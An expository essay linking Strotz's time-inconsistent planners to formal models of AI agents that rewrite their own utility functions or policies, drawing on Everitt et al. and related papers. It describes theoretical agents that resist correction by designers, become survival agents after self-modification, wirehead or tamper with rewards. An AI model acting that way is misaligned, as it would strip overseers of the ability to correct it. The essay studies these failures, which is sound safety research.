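# How self-modifying AI agents correspond to Strotz's naive, sophisticated and precommitting planners

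## What planner types did Strotz describe?

An agent's plans are time-inconsistent when the plan that is best today stops being best later, though the agent has learned nothing unexpected in between. The economist Robert Strotz gave the problem its standard form in the mid-1950s, for a person spreading consumption over time. In his account, the person may overlook the coming change in preferences, allow for it, or bind the later self in advance.

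Half a century later, AI theorists met a similar problem when they studied self-modification, in which an artificial agent changes its own later policy or utility function. They defined several idealised agents. Some overlook such a change, some allow for it, and some have reason to exploit it. These agents broadly resemble Strotz's planners, but whether they match depends on what each predicts about its later behaviour and whose preferences it judges by. The comparison therefore needs exact definitions, starting with Strotz's.

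A *history* is a record of what an agent does and what follows. A *utility function* scores possible histories, and a *policy* gives the agent's next action for every history. A *discount function* is the set of weights that an agent at one date gives to benefits at later dates. Discounting alone can produce time-inconsistency. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), which extends Strotz's analysis to reinforcement learning, gives a familiar example. Many people would prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, yet would take $20 now over $50 in three weeks. After three years, the first choice becomes the second, so their preference reverses.

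### The model

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considers a person with a given stock of consumption to use up between date 0 and date T. There is no risk. At the present date τ the person ranks every possible consumption path C by the score

Φ_τ = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt.

The function u gives the utility of consuming C(t) at calendar date t. The discount function λ weights that utility according to t − τ, the distance between date t and the present date τ. Strotz sets λ(0) = 1, so present utility counts in full.

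Strotz's model uses u and λ to separate two reasons for caring more about one date than another. He gives the example of champagne on 26 September. Any importance the date has because it is his birthday is part of u, and is the same in March as on the day before. λ covers any importance it has because it is close, so that weight changes as September approaches. Because u does not depend on τ, the passage of time doesn't change the utility of champagne on a given date. It only shifts the weights forward along the calendar, and the weight for any given delay stays the same.

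This is a narrow kind of preference change. Strotz allowed u to depend on consumption at other dates in any way, however complicated, but he wrote that consistent planning becomes "more involved" if the present date enters the problem other than through the sliding weights. An AI agent that rewrites its own utility function may change what it values at a date, which is a change in u. Strotz added that his analysis still holds at any fixed date for a person who ignores such changes when deciding what to do now.

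### When plans hold

Suppose the person at date τ has found the best path. Moving a sliver of consumption from one remaining date to another must then gain nothing. So the weighted marginal utility λ(t − τ) · u_C(t) is equal at all remaining dates, where u_C(t) is the extra utility from a little more consumption at t. For any two remaining dates s and t,

u_C(s) / u_C(t) = λ(t − τ) / λ(s − τ).

The left side depends only on the path, so if the person is to keep to that path as τ advances, the right side must also stay the same. For dates one unit apart, this means the ratio λ(n + 1)/λ(n) must equal the same number k however far away the dates are. With λ(0) = 1, the weights are then 1, k, k², k³ and so on, or λ(t − τ) = k^(t − τ). Strotz works in continuous time and reaches the same formula by showing that the logarithm of λ must have a constant slope.

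Conversely, if the discount function is k^(t − τ), the ranking of paths stays the same as τ advances. Because k^(t − τ) = k^(−τ) · k^t, the change in τ multiplies every path's score by the same positive number. Strotz called this the "harmony case"; economists now call it exponential discounting, and computer scientists call it geometric discounting. In his example, a person in 1956 divides consumption between 1957 and 1958 using the same relative weights they will use in 1957, so the later self confirms the division.

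Exponential discounting is the only consistent case because Strotz lets λ depend on distance alone. Lattimore and Hutter drop that assumption. They give the self at time-step k its own list of weights, d^k, and prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when each later list is a rescaled copy of the first: for every k there is a positive number α_k such that d^k_t = α_k · d^1_t for all t ≥ k. An agent that counts all rewards before some fixed calendar date equally and none afterwards meets this condition without discounting exponentially. If the weights must depend only on distance from the present, as in Strotz, then only geometric lists meet it. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, reaches the same conclusion in continuous time.

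### Three paths and two selves

A small example from Lattimore and Hutter shows how Strotz's planner types differ. There are three periods. In the first, the agent can take a reward of 4 and get nothing afterwards, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, in the second period it can take 3 and get nothing afterwards, or take 1 and then get 3 in the last period.

The period-one self gives the three periods weights of 2, 1 and 2. The period-two self gives the two remaining periods weights of 3 and 1. The value of a path is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by its period's weight.

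| Reward path | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | 8 | no choice left |
| (1, 3, 0) | 5 | 9 |
| (1, 1, 3) | 9 | 6 |

The first self likes (1, 1, 3) best. But that path runs through the second self, who prefers (1, 3, 0) by 9 to 6. (The published inequality has the first self's weights on one side by mistake, which would make it read 9 > 9.)

The second self's weights of 3 and 1 are not the first self's weights moved forward by one period, so strictly the example belongs to Lattimore and Hutter's wider setting. Moving the first self's weights forward would give the second self weights of 2 and 1, but it would still make the same choice, because the two paths would be worth 6 and 5. To remove the conflict, the second self would have to weigh periods two and three in the first self's ratio of 1 to 2. It would then value (1, 3, 0) at 3 and (1, 1,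 3) at 7, and would carry out the plan.

### Overlooking the conflict: the naive planner

Strotz's first type of planner does not foresee the conflict between present and later preferences. At each date, this person chooses the best plan by present preferences and starts on it, then at the next date chooses again with the weights measured from that date. As a result, the person follows only the start of each plan and completes none of them. Strotz called such a person a "spendthrift" because he supposed that most people overweight the near future. He noted that weights rising with distance would instead produce a miser, who keeps saving for a purchase but always postpones it.

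A *naive planner* judges by present preferences and assumes that later selves will follow the present plan. In the example, the naive planner sets out for (1, 1, 3), expecting 9. The second self then takes (1, 3, 0), and the first self gets 5, which is less than either alternative would have given. The planner is right about the rewards and its own present preferences, and its only mistake is about what it will do in period two.

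That one false belief can leave an agent with no reward at all. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent may stop at any step and collect a reward, which grows the longer it waits: 1/2 at the first step, then 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. The agent gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and none to later steps. At the first step it prefers waiting for 2/3 to taking 1/2, and at the second it prefers waiting for 3/4 to taking 2/3. It always intends to stop at the next step but never does, so it collects nothing.

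Strotz did not expect everyone to stay naive. He wrote that a person who keeps abandoning past plans may learn to distrust his own future behaviour. A partially naive planner, who falls between the naive and sophisticated types, foresees that his preferences will change but misjudges by how much.

The distinction between naive and sophisticated planners probably comes from Strotz, and the names from Robert Pollak. Strotz used "naively" once, in passing, of people who resolve now what they will do later, and he called no planner "sophisticated". Later economists trace the pair of terms to a 1968 paper by Pollak. Tyson says the terminology is "apparently due to" him, while Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner (2021), in *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight*, state without qualification that Pollak introduced the naive and the sophisticated agent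 while clarifying Strotz's ideas. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), credit both men with setting out the two assumptions about foresight.

### Allowing for it: the sophisticated planner

A person who sees the conflict but cannot prevent it can still plan around it. In what Strotz called "the strategy of consistent planning", the person treats future disobedience as a constraint, like the budget, and chooses the best plan that later selves will follow. Such a person is now called a *sophisticated planner*, someone who judges plans by present preferences and correctly predicts what later selves will do.

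In the example, the sophisticated planner reasons backwards. Its second self would choose (1, 3, 0) if given the chance, so (1, 1, 3) is out of reach. In period one, the planner therefore chooses between stopping, which is worth 8, and going on, which is worth 5. It stops and takes (4, 0, 0).

Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, distinguish naive from sophisticated choice by the order of calculation. Let U⁽¹⁾ be the first period's utility function, covering consumption in all three periods, and U⁽²⁾ the second period's, covering consumption in the last two. A naive planner chooses the whole plan that maximises U⁽¹⁾, carries out the first step, and only then uses U⁽²⁾ to choose the rest. A sophisticated planner first uses U⁽²⁾ to work out what the second self would do after each possible first step, then uses U⁽¹⁾ to choose the first step, taking those reactions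 as given. These definitions allow the two utility functions to differ in more than their discount weights, so they are easier to apply than Strotz's own formula to agents whose goals change.

Naive and sophisticated planners have the same preferences at every date but make different predictions about their later choices. A sophisticated planner's later selves are also sophisticated, and each responds to the selves that come after it. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, show how easily intuition goes wrong here, since people may imagine the planner correcting for the mistakes of naive later selves. Whether the later selves are naive or sophisticated matters over a long life, but not when there is only one later choice, as in the three-path example.

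Behaviour may not reveal a planner's type. Pollak found that when utility is the logarithm of consumption, a naive and a sophisticated person with the same stock to consume save exactly the same share in every period. Groneck and colleagues extend this to a family of utility functions with a parameter θ, which measures how strongly a person resists uneven consumption over time. The logarithmic case is θ = 1. In their basic model, the sophisticated person saves at least as large a share as the naive one when θ is above 1, and at most as large a share when it is below 1. The shape of the discount function does not affect which of them saves more. So a correspondence between economic planners and AI agents has to rest on what they predict and value, because their actions can coincide by accident.

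In the three-path example, foresight raises the first self's result from 5 to 8. One can infer from the definitions that foresight never hurts the first self when there is only one later choice, because the later self acts the same way whether the planner is naive or sophisticated, and the sophisticated planner picks the best first step given that behaviour. With more later choices, it can. O'Donoghue and Rabin study activities with an immediate reward, such as seeing a film, where a person with a bias towards the present is tempted to act too soon. A sophisticated person knows that she will give in near the end, so she sees less point in holding out just before that, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier period. A naive person waits longer because she overrates her later willpower, and may end up better off by the standard of her long-run preferences.

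With immediate costs, by contrast, they find that the sophisticated person always does at least as well as the naive one. *Sophisticated present bias*, a chapter of an online text on behavioural economics, gives a library fine as an example. The borrower can pay $10 today, $15 next week or $25 the week after, and any payment not due today feels half as large. The naive borrower plans to pay $15 next week, because it feels like $7.50. Next week, however, the $25 feels like $12.50, which is less than the $15 then due, so the borrower waits again and pays $25. The sophisticated borrower foresees this and pays $10 today.

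For his consumption problem, Strotz also proposed that a consistent planner replace the true discount function with the exponential function that has the same slope at the present moment. Pollak showed that this solution was flawed, but the definition of consistent planning does not depend on it.

### Binding the later self: precommitment

Strotz's other strategy for a person who sees the conflict is *precommitment*, which means removing or penalising later options so that later selves carry out the present plan. Strotz opens his paper with a passage from the *Odyssey* in which the speaker asks to be bound and tells his companions to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. His own examples come from everyday life, such as people joining Christmas savings clubs that pay poor interest. Strotz himself took his annual salary in twelve instalments when he could have had it in nine, and gave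 up the interest. He also counted the worker who is always in debt as someone who commonly precommits, since creditors hold the worker to a choice he would later like to escape.

In the three-path example, precommitment means closing off (1, 3, 0) before period two. The second self must then follow (1, 1, 3), and the first self gets its full 9. Without a way to commit, a sophisticated planner gets 8, so it would give up as much as 1 unit of first-self value for the commitment. The naive planner would give up nothing, because it already expects 9. Lattimore and Hutter do not work this case out, but these results follow directly from their numbers.

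O'Donoghue and Rabin likewise argue that only sophisticated people would want a smaller set of choices, since naive people don't worry about what their later selves will choose. A precommitting planner therefore has the same foresight as a sophisticated one, plus a device for binding the later self. If that device is among the options in period one, ordinary backward reasoning will select it whenever its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Strotz held that, under certainty, a person who sees the conflict between present and later preferences always prefers to precommit, and turns to consistent planning only when precommitment is impossible.

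Lattimore and Hutter use "precommitment" more loosely than Strotz. Their example of a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning is precommitment in Strotz's sense. But they also describe the policy found by backward reasoning as a formal version of the same idea, and in the three-path example that policy yields 8, the result of consistent planning. The payoffs of precommitment and consistent planning differ by the value of the binding device.

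The first self gains at the second self's expense. By its own weights, the second self gets 6 instead of 9. Strotz saw no neutral standard for settling such disputes. He described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals", so choosing between them raises the same difficulties as comparing the welfare of different people. When economists say that a naive planner loses 4 units in this example, they are judging the outcome by the first self's weights.

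Because precommitment is so attractive, Strotz thought its limited use needed more explanation than the cases where people do use it. He explained it by people's uncertainty about both their later tastes and their later opportunities. People will give something up to bind themselves, but they will also do so to keep their options open, and he judged the second motive to be "of overwhelming importance" in the details of behaviour.

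Extending the example shows the trade-off, though neither paper takes this step. Suppose the final reward of 3 on the path (1, 1, 3) has a probability p of not arriving, and the agent finds out only after it has committed. The path is then worth 3 to the first self if the reward doesn't arrive and 9 if it does, or 9 − 6p on average. Stopping at once is still worth 8, so if p is greater than one sixth, the first self does better to take the 4 and leave its successor unbound.

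## How do AI theorists model an agent that can change its own utility function?

An AI agent that can rewrite its own code can choose its successor's preferences, whereas Strotz's planner can at most restrict what its later selves do.

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would tend to protect its utility function from change, because it is more likely to reach a goal if its future versions pursue the same goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, the argument holds only for an agent that judges the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts how its modified successors will act.

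### Actions that select the next agent

The model starts from the usual set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step t, the agent takes an action a_t and then observes a percept e_t from the environment. The agent's belief, ρ, assigns each percept a nonzero probability after any history and action. A utility function u gives the history up to each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these scores, multiplying the score n steps ahead by γⁿ, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

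These weights are geometric, and Strotz found that planners who discount geometrically keep to their plans. Discounting alone therefore cannot make an agent in this model abandon its plans. Any conflict between its earlier and later versions must come from a change in the utility function or the policy.

Everitt and colleagues then split each action into two parts. In the utility-modification version of the model, an action is a pair:

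a_t = (ǎ_t, u_{t+1}).

One part of each action, the world part ǎ_t, affects the environment. The other part sets u_{t+1}, the agent's utility function at the next step. The agent's next version chooses the action that is best by u_{t+1}, and that action sets u_{t+2}. The agent can keep its current utility function by selecting it again.

In the policy-modification version, the second part of the action names the policy that takes over at the next step. The names could be computer programs, for example. The model uses names because the set of actions cannot include every possible policy. A policy assigns an action to every history, so there are more possible policies than actions, and some policies must go without a name.

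The two versions are nearly equivalent. An agent that adopts a new utility function also adopts the policy that is best by that function. Conversely, at least in the ordinary setting without self-modification, every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives a score of 1 when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise.

Self-modification in this sense includes accidents. A Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer has changed its later policy, just as a program that edits its own source code has. Ordinary learning doesn't count, because a policy maps whole histories to actions. A program may respond differently to the same situation after more experience, but a single policy can describe it both before and after it learns.

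The agent in this model has more power than a real one would. It can make any available modification at any step without giving anything up, and it knows exactly what each one does. Nobody else can modify it or reverse its changes.

### Leaving modifications out of the score

Let h_k be the history up to and including step k, and let ȟ_k be the same history with the second part of every action deleted. A function is *modification-independent* if it gives the same output for any two histories that are identical after this deletion. Everitt and colleagues assume that the belief and all utility functions are modification-independent.

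As a result, no utility function can depend directly on a rewrite, and the rewrite itself does not affect the environment. For an agent with a fixed standard of evaluation, a rewrite can matter only through the actions that follow from it.

Designers might instead try a utility function that penalises every rewrite, but this would also penalise useful ones, such as a rewrite that speeds up the agent's computations and leaves its behaviour essentially the same. It may be hard to write a penalty that spares only the useful rewrites. Everitt and colleagues therefore ask whether an agent can have reason to avoid harmful rewrites without any such penalty.

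### Which policy will act?

Suppose an agent starts with policy π₁, and its first action installs π₂. A prediction of what happens next can take the change into account or leave it out. The model has a probability distribution over histories for each case:

- Under the *realistic measure*, ρ_re, the policy in force at each step chooses the action. π₁ chooses the first action, π₂ the second, and whatever policy π₂ installs chooses the third.
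- Under the *ignorant measure*, ρ_ig, π₁ chooses every action, even after the agent has installed something else.

Percepts follow the same belief ρ under both measures. In a history under the ignorant measure, π₁ can still act at step 2 after the agent installs π₂ at step 1.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its expected total discounted score under its initial utility function, u₁, using probabilities from the realistic measure. They assume for this purpose that u₁ captures what the designers want. They thus evaluate the agent by its first self's preferences, like the economists who measure a naive planner's losses using the first self's weights.

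### Three ways to value an action

An agent that can modify itself has to settle two things before it can compare actions. It needs a utility function to judge the future by, and it needs a prediction of which policy will act. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that settle them differently. Let Q be the value, at step t, of taking action a_t after the history so far. The three value functions are:

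Hedonistic: Q^he = E_ig [ Σ_{k≥t} γ^(k−t) · u_{k+1}(ȟ_k) ]

Ignorant: Q^ig = E_ig [ Σ_{k≥t} γ^(k−t) · u_t(ȟ_k) ]

Realistic: Q^re = E_re [ Σ_{k≥t} γ^(k−t) · u_t(ȟ_k) ]

Each formula adds up the scores for every step k from the current step t onward. The factor γ^(k−t) discounts each score by its distance from the present, and ȟ_k is the history up to step k without the record of modifications. E is the expected value given the history so far and the action a_t. The subscript on E shows whether the probabilities come from the ignorant or the realistic measure.

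The subscript on u shows which utility function the agent uses to score each step. The ignorant and realistic agents score the whole future with u_t, the function they have when they choose. The hedonistic agent scores step k with u_{k+1}, the function that its action at step k selects. If it switches to a function that assigns higher utilities, it therefore counts the gain starting with the step at which it switches.

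Everitt and colleagues summarise the three agents in a table, with this content:

| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy expected to act | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Promotes it | Becoming a survival agent |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | Indifferent | Self-damage |
| Realistic | Current | Future | Discourages it | Resisting modification |

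A *survival agent* cares only about its own continued existence. The entry "either" means that the hedonistic agent has the same problem however it predicts its later actions. Its formula uses the ignorant measure, but Everitt and colleagues point out that the realistic measure gives the same result.

For the ignorant and realistic agents, a new utility function affects only what later versions do, so changing the function is just one way of changing the policy. When the hedonistic agent changes its utility function, it also changes how it scores the future.

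The word "ignorant" describes how this agent evaluates actions. A designer who assumes that actions can never affect the agent itself will typically build an ignorant agent, but an agent with an accurate model of self-modification could also rank its actions by the ignorant value function.

### The three-path example in this model

Lattimore and Hutter's three-path example can be adjusted to fit the model of Everitt and colleagues, who do not discuss it. The first self's weights of 2, 1 and 2 are not geometric, so they have to become part of the utility function. This is possible because the length of a history shows which period it has reached. The utility function u₁ multiplies each period's reward by that period's weight, cancels the model's discounting, and gives 0 to everything after the third period. Dividing all the scores by one large constant keeps them between 0 and 1 without changing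 any ranking. The same steps turn the second self's weights of 3 and 1 into another utility function, so the change in discount weights becomes a change in the utility function.

In the first period the agent now makes two choices at once. It stops or continues, and it keeps u₁ or installs the second self's function. Leaving out the common constant, the actions have these values:

| First-period action | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
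|---|---|---|
| Stop | 8 | 8 |
| Continue and keep u₁ | 9 | 9 |
| Continue and install the second self's function | 9 | 5 |

Both agents judge by u₁, so they differ only in the last row. The ignorant agent expects to keep following its current policy and reach (1, 1, 3), whatever function it installs. The realistic agent predicts that a successor with the second self's function will take (1, 3, 0), which is worth only 5 by u₁.

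Unlike Strotz's planner, the agent can continue and keep its present preferences.

### A chess player that can award itself full marks

Everitt and colleagues illustrate their results with a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The agent's utility function, u₁, equals the latest reward. The designer wants the agent to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets it submit a command that changes its utility function to a constant 1.

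**The hedonistic agent makes the change.** Let u′ be the function that gives every history a score of 1. By Theorem 14, a policy that selects u′ at every step is optimal under the hedonistic value function, whatever actions it takes in the world. No score exceeds 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. A policy that always selects u′ reaches this maximum because the function it has just installed scores every step 1. The chess agent could match this while keeping u₁ only by scoring 1 at every step.

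After the change, the agent values all chess moves equally. It cares only that nobody restores the old function, which is how a hedonistic agent might come to care only about survival. Everitt and colleagues add that milder failures are possible, in which the agent does not care whether anyone shuts it down, but they don't work out which conditions lead to which outcome.

They also distinguish this change from *wireheading*, in which an agent interferes with the evidence or reward that reaches it from the environment. A chess agent that hacked the game program to report constant victories would be wireheading without changing its utility function. None of the three theorems rules out wireheading.

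**The ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications.** Theorem 15 compares two policies that differ only in the modification they make after one particular history. If the utility function and all the policies involved are modification-independent, the two have the same ignorant value. This is because the ignorant measure takes all later actions from the policy being evaluated, not from the policy that the modification installs, so the choice of modification doesn't change any later action, percept or score in the calculation.

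The ignorant chess agent values a strong move the same whether it keeps u₁ or installs the constant function, because it predicts strong play afterwards either way. It is therefore indifferent to the change, and an arbitrary way of breaking ties could lead it to install a policy that plays terribly. In the three-path example, the two values of 9 reflect the same indifference. Everitt and colleagues conclude that both the hedonistic and the ignorant value functions have optimal policies whose actual performance is arbitrarily bad.

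The realistic agent declines to adopt a constant utility function because it foresees that a successor with one would have no reason to win. It judges that successor's games by u₁, so the change would reduce its reward.

Theorem 16 makes this general. Suppose the belief and u₁ are modification-independent, and the initial policy π₁ is optimal by the realistic value function. Let h be any history that the agent can reach by following π₁ and the policies that it and its successors install, and let π_t be the policy in force at that point. Then

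Q₁^re(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁^re(h, π₁(h)).

The subscript 1 means that u₁, the original utility function, measures the value. By that measure, the action the current policy chooses is worth just as much as the action the original policy would have chosen.

The proof is by induction. The first action is optimal by assumption. Suppose the agent acts optimally at step t but installs a successor that would choose badly after some percept. The agent could have taken the same world action and installed π₁ instead, which would have been at least as good after every percept and strictly better after that one. Since every percept has a positive probability, this alternative would have had a higher expected value. That contradicts the assumption that the agent acted optimally at step t, so the successor must also act optimally.

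Under Theorem 16, a realistic agent may still modify itself. It may, for example, replace u₁ with a function that halves every score, because the ranking of actions stays the same. Everitt and colleagues call the modifications that the theorem permits "essentially harmless".

They also concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the realistic value function is defined as the paper's measure of performance. Theorem 16 adds the guarantee that an agent that chooses well by u₁ will not hand control to a successor that chooses badly by u₁.

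The proof depends on the agent being able to select π₁ again at every step. Everitt and colleagues reason that weaker agents have fewer opportunities to modify themselves, so the reassuring result should also apply to them. That inference is safe if the weaker agent lacks some ways of changing itself, but it doesn't cover an agent that can't stay the same, such as a person whose preferences shift over time.

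Even where the theorem applies, its benefit depends on u₁ being the right function. If the designers made a mistake in u₁, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended the agent to learn its values by updating its utility function as it gains experience, it will want to become an agent that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring its environment, because exploration methods typically lower an agent's expected utility.

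### Why the guarantee covers only the histories actually reached

Theorem 16 does not cover a policy's instructions for histories that cannot happen. The value of installing a policy is an average over the histories that can still happen, so instructions for any other history do not affect it.

Suppose the chess agent opens with a knight move and, in the same action, installs a new policy. The new policy plays superbly in every game that starts with that knight move but randomly in any that starts with a pawn move. Under u₁, this policy is as good as one that plays superbly in every game, because the agent has already moved the knight. A realistic agent may therefore install it.

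The gap is limited to histories in which the agent itself would have acted differently. The successor must still respond well to any move by the opponent, because the agent's belief gives every percept a positive probability. The gap is harmless within the model because the agent always carries out the action it has chosen. A physical agent presumably has less protection. If a fault made it play the pawn move after installing the new policy, it could play the rest of the game at random without contradicting the theorem.

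### Earlier models of self-modification

The idea that a machine should judge changes to itself by its existing goals is older than this model. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that runs an ordinary problem-solving routine alongside a search for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows about the environment, and a utility function, which is typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of its lifetime. The machine rewrites itself only when it has found a proof that

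utility of making the rewrite now > utility of leaving the code as it is.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it continues the search. The proof must therefore show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for any alternative the search might find later. Schmidhuber concluded that each such rewrite is globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. The machine may also replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one.

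The Gödel machine thus judges by its current utility function and takes its successors' behaviour into account, like the realistic agent. The main difference is that a Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, while the agents of Everitt and colleagues know the expected value of every action.

Schmidhuber noted that self-improvement could make a machine less intelligent. If an environment gives the most reward for repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its more time-consuming software, including the proof searcher.

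Orseau and Ring (2011) examined a similar trade, the "Simpleton Gambit", in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it as an offer of a very large reward, more than the agent could otherwise get, in return for a modification that leaves it able to take only some default action. An agent that maximises utility would accept, but if it is mistaken about the offer, it gets very little and can no longer do anything about it.

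Orseau and Ring based their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal of a reinforcement-learning agent, which no computer could run. They compared agents that seek reward, a specific goal, correct predictions or knowledge, and asked whether each would modify itself to its own detriment. In this model the environment can read the agent's code but cannot change it.

Ring and Orseau's companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, drops that restriction. At each step the agent proposes code to run next, and the environment returns the code the agent will actually run, which may be different. The agent can also program a "delusion box", a device that alters its observations before they reach it. Ring and Orseau argue that a reinforcement-learning agent in this position can come to behave like a survival agent.

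To value an action, the agent considers each observation that might follow and the new code that would come with it. It works out what that code would do next and scores the result by the utility function in its present code. The valuation again combines the current utility function with the future policy.

The reinforcement-learning agent in that paper gives full weight to rewards up to a fixed number of steps ahead and none to later ones, instead of discounting geometrically. This window moves forward with the agent, so its plans can fail even if its code never changes. The same happens to Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which waits forever for a larger reward.

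*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) came closer to the later notation. In its model, a policy produces both an action and the next policy, within fixed limits on computing time and memory. The value of a policy is the expected utility of the next step plus the value of the policy that takes over. The environment's response depends on past actions and observations but not on the sequence of policies, much as modification independence requires. The paper then extended the model to cases where the environment sets the next policy, and finally to one where the environment also carries out all the agent's computations.

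Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved the result closest to Theorem 16. He had proposed a kind of utility function that would keep an agent from deluding itself about its environment, and wanted to know whether the agent might get round this by changing the function. In his model, as in the later one, a policy π maps each history h to an action a′ and a successor policy π′. Its value is

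v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′),

where ha′ is the history h followed by the action a′, and the last term averages over the observations that may come next.

His Proposition 4 states that the optimal policy π* always selects itself as its successor, provided that γ is constant, the environment can neither read nor change the agent's program, and the agent switches policy only for a strict improvement. If π* switched to another policy, the switch would have to bring a strictly higher value, so the new policy would have to do better than π* after at least one possible observation. But π* already picks the best combination of action and successor after every history, so no policy can do better.

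The assumption about strict improvement means that an agent stays the same when changing itself would be equally good. Hibbard thought this reasonable, asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain. Schmidhuber's main version of the Gödel machine has a similar rule, but he also allowed a variant that rewrites itself as soon as it can prove the change will not make things worse.

Everitt and colleagues argue that, because of the rule, Hibbard's result shows only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. They prove a similar existence result. Any chain of policies that install one another produces some sequence of actions, and a single fixed policy could have produced the same actions. So one can take the best policy for an agent that cannot modify itself and have it select itself at every step, and no policy will be better by the realistic standard.

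Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues consider this more relevant to safety because designers want a guarantee "that things cannot go wrong rather than things can go right". They also note that Hibbard's statement is true of ignorant agents. Staying the same is always among the best options for such an agent, but so is taking the same action in the world and installing a successor that plays terrible chess.

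## Is the ignorant agent a naive planner?

The ignorant agent's definition is very close to the naive planner's. Both judge the future by their present preferences and assume they will carry out their present plan. The main difference is that the naive planner's preferences change whatever he does, while the ignorant agent's change only if it changes them itself. As a result, the naive planner loses systematically, but whether the ignorant agent loses depends on how it chooses between options it considers equally good.

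### Who has connected the two literatures?

Lattimore and Hutter brought Strotz's work into AI theory, first extending it in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011). The longer version of that paper contains the three-path example. Hutter also co-authored the 2016 paper that defines the ignorant agent, but that paper doesn't use the connection to Strotz's work. Everitt and colleagues cite Lattimore and Hutter only for a proof that an optimal policy exists, and they don't cite Strotz.

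A later paper from the same group, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), comes closer. It considers agents whose reward function, the reinforcement-learning version of a utility function, may change while they operate. At each step, a current-reward-function agent evaluates the whole future by its reward function at that step. It may therefore spend several steps pushing rocks into a goal area, then push them out again once its function rewards diamonds instead. The paper calls this behaviour "time-inconsistent" and cites Lattimore and Hutter for the term.

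It then distinguishes two ways for such an agent to plan. "TI-considering" agents take account of later changes to the reward function when they predict their own actions, and "TI-ignoring" agents do not. Like a naive planner, a TI-ignoring agent chooses each action as if it will also control all the later ones. A footnote identifies the TI-considering agent with the realistic agent of 2016, but the corresponding footnote for the TI-ignoring agent doesn't mention the ignorant agent.

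Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, apply the economists' terms to an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that may be able to rewrite its utility function. They cite Pollak on planning and Omohundro on goal preservation, but not the 2016 paper. To their knowledge, nobody had yet modelled agents that can make their time-inconsistent preferences consistent.

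Two other papers draw on both literatures. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) extends the 2016 model but cites Strotz only on exponential discounting. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses the economics of changing tastes and the TI-ignoring design in separate appendices. None of these works appears to state explicitly that the ignorant agent is a naive planner, so the match has to be inferred from the definitions.

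An ignorant agent is not necessarily a naive planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) uses "ignorant" to mean having false or uncertain beliefs, and treats time-inconsistency as a separate trait. The paper's naive agent corresponds well to Strotz's naive planner because it assumes that its future self will value options as its present self does.

### The mixed policy

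The best link between the two types is what Lattimore and Hutter call the *mixed policy*. Let d^t be the list of discount weights the agent uses at step t, and let π*[d^t] be a policy that is optimal by those weights. After any history h that has reached step t, the mixed policy takes the action

π_mixed(h) = π*[d^t](h).

The agent carries out only the first action of each plan, as the naive planner does. Lattimore and Hutter attribute this policy to an agent that "believes it is time-consistent, but may not be". *Me, myself and I* (2020), a mathematical paper on time-inconsistent control, similarly describes a naive agent as one who revises her strategy without accounting for future revisions.

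Replacing the weights d^t with the utility function u_t turns this into a description of the ignorant agent:

π_ignorant(h) = π*[u_t](h).

Here π*[u_t] is a policy that is optimal according to u_t if the agent keeps following that policy. The version of the agent acting at step t takes the policy's first action. If that action installs a new utility function, the next version does the same with u_{t+1}. Neither version takes into account that it may be replaced. Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a list of weights fixed in advance, while the self-modifying agent writes its list of utility functions as it goes.

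The ignorant agent makes no mistake if nothing changes its utility function, because the 2016 model discounts exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) compares naive and sophisticated policies with "resolute" policies, which maximise expected reward as calculated from the initial state. Under exponential discounting, the naive, sophisticated and resolute policies are the same, and they are optimal.

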